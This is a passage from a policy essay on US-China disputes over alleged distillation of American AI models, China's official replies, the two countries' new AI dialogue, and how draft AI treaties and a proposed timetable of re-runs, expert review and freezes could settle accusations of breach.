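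The agencies published less about the Chinese government's role. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction and only inferred that the government was aware. The American companies had given some figures. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so its figures are not an independent source for third parties.

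Readers can check some of what the agencies published, and at least one passage looks wrong. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, so the agencies may have confused several versions, and the mistake does not show that the copying never happened. An accused state that saw a draft could get this kind of mistake corrected, as Russia did with the name of the MH17 warhead.

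### China's replies

China first replied through its Ministry of Commerce. Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates the reply to 27 July. The ministry said the American actions "lack any actual evidence", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry also used the argument about release dates. CSET notes that it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

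China answered the September accusation within a day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also used on Chinese models. The ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" and threatened countermeasures if the United States took action against Chinese companies.

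In its full statement, however, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) did not ask to see logs or account records or propose a joint check. Most of the statement was about American motives. The ministry may have expected a refusal, or may not have wanted to know the answer. It may also have thought the facts were irrelevant, since no rule between the two countries forbids distillation. A treaty would remove that last reason, because the states would already have agreed on what counts as a breach.

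An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, made the more useful objection. *China rebuts US "AI distillation" accusations* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him as saying that whether or not the companies had used American models' output, the claim that distillation was the core of their work did not fit the public evidence. He cited the companies' published work on training with fewer chips and lower numerical precision. His objection leaves open whether they copied at all, but unlike the ministry's reply, it identifies a claim that somebody could test.

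China also rejected a theft claim that had been tried in an American court. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the State Department imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected to Ding. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

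The sanctioned companies had not been on trial, so Beijing had some reason to treat the court's verdict as incomplete. Still, the court narrowed the case against Ding without bringing the two governments closer to agreement. The MH17 case had a similar outcome. An AI agreement should probably not rely on the accused state's consent to show that its procedure has worked.

### What the United States and China have agreed

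The Ministry of Commerce kept asking for talks. On 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. In response, the ministry asked Washington to make full use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

That dialogue was a month old. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September that the two governments had set it up and that the United States had proposed a system for them to warn each other about AI incidents (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After a summit later that week, the White House said the dialogue group would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant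 on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the warning channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

The closest thing to a commitment on testing is a remark Bessent made in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes him as expecting the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This could mean anything from a seminar to shared software, and it does not give either country the right to see the other's results.

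President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

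By late November 2026 the two governments had apparently announced no joint test and no procedure for contesting one. Even a modest exchange on testing could prepare for such a procedure. Each side could run the same public tasks on the same open-weight model and compare scores. The scores would probably differ, as CAISI's and DeepSeek's did on SWE-Bench Verified. While neither side stood accused, they could then trace the cause without revealing any secrets to each other.

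### What AI treaty proposals offer

The most detailed draft treaty, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mostly avoids the problem by limiting computing power instead of capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

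A state accused under these rules would be much better placed than one accused on a secret test score, because inspectors can count chips and the state can open a building to show that there are none inside. It also wouldn't need to know how the accuser had heard about the building. North Korea could similarly have cleared itself by letting inspectors into the two sites in the satellite photographs.

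But the limit on computing power would not prevent dangerous capabilities forever. Scher and colleagues expect models trained within it to become more capable as algorithms improve, so they would also restrict some research. They propose to check compliance with those restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. An accuser could hardly share a whistleblower's name or a full record of what they had said, so the accused state would again have to answer evidence it could not study.

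Scher and colleagues do not expect the United States and China to trust a common inspector. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the draft also supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so that each government could check for itself. This should work well when the suspect is a third country. Washington and Beijing could compare findings, and a conclusion they both supported would be hard to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda. The arrangement would help much less if the United States accused China, because each government would have its own evidence and conclusion, and others would have to choose between them.

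The draft's Executive Council would have the same weakness. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others later. Neither could outvote the other, so a dispute between them would need judges from outside the council.

Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections among the methods for finding hidden chips, and concede that verification could leak sensitive information. An agreement would therefore need penalties for leaks. Penalties for individual inspectors alone would be weak, because a government can protect its own spy. The agreement could instead suspend a state's right to nominate experts after a leak by one of its nationals. That would hurt a state that expected to use the procedure again but have little effect on one about to leave the agreement.

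*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking rules on large-scale AI work. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. This would help an accused state, because a false alarm from one method could be checked against the others. But much of the hardware still has to be built and tested, and a record of chip use cannot show whether a finished model can carry out a cyberattack.

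### A sequence with deadlines

If an agreement does limit capability, the states could use the arrangements one after another, starting with the one that reveals least. The timetable below, which no government has proposed, illustrates this for an open-weight model, with deadlines short enough to matter.

| Days | Step | If the accusing state refuses | If the accused state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
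| 0–14 | The accuser files its score, counting rule, computing budget and file hashes, and the accused state replies | The claim lapses | The procedure continues without a reply |
| 15–45 | Observed re-run on 200 fresh tasks | The claim lapses | The re-run goes ahead with neutral observers only |
| 46–60 | A cleared expert and two panel members read 20 passes, which the accused state picks at random from the re-run | Each withheld pass counts as a failure | A neutral official draws the sample, and the panel members read alone |
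| 61–120 | If the readers find errors or disagree, the full panel reads the rest | The finding is "breach not shown" | The panel decides without its comments |

Withholding many passes would lower the score substantially. If the re-run again produced 116 passes and the accuser withheld all 20 in the sample, the score would drop to 96 out of 200, or 48%, which is within the limit. An accuser with one very sensitive task could still withhold it and lose only half a percentage point.

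Refusal is a harder problem when the accused state's model is closed, because the re-run needs that state's help. The agreement should not treat refusal as a confession. Suppose 70% of guilty states and 40% of innocent ones would refuse to supply a closed model. A third party that put the chance of a breach at 60% after the accusation should raise it to about 72% after a refusal. That might justify closer monitoring or a ban on releasing the model, but it only weakly supports sanctions. The accused state could avoid the penalty for refusing by offering another way to check, such as running the test in an enclave in a third country.

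The order of the steps should depend on what the accused state disputes. If it suspects that the accuser invented the results, the re-run should come first. But if it accepts the score and disputes the grading, the readers could start with transcripts from the first test, which could save the states a month and 200 fresh tasks.

The main objection to any such timetable is that delay helps a violator. Four months is half of the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a state could finish a new model in that time. If the model is open-weight, some of the harm can no longer be prevented, because people have downloaded the file and nobody can recall it. A quick verdict would then mainly affect what the developer releases next. Delay matters more with a closed model, because the state could keep using the forbidden capability until the process ends.

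A temporary freeze would reduce the advantage. From the day of the accusation, the accused state would not deploy the model more widely or train a successor from it. If a breach is 60% likely, the freeze is worth imposing if four months' use of a forbidden model would do more than two-thirds (0.4/0.6) as much harm as freezing a permitted one. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would easily meet that condition.

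An automatic freeze would also encourage false accusations, because a state could hold back a rival for four months with a bad test. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar risk by giving its Executive Council 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, by a three-quarters vote, if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. An AI agreement could copy that vote and delay the freeze until the re-run had confirmed the score on day 45. It could also require the accusing state to submit its own strongest model to the same 200 tasks, which would discourage a state from alleging a breach that it was committing itself.
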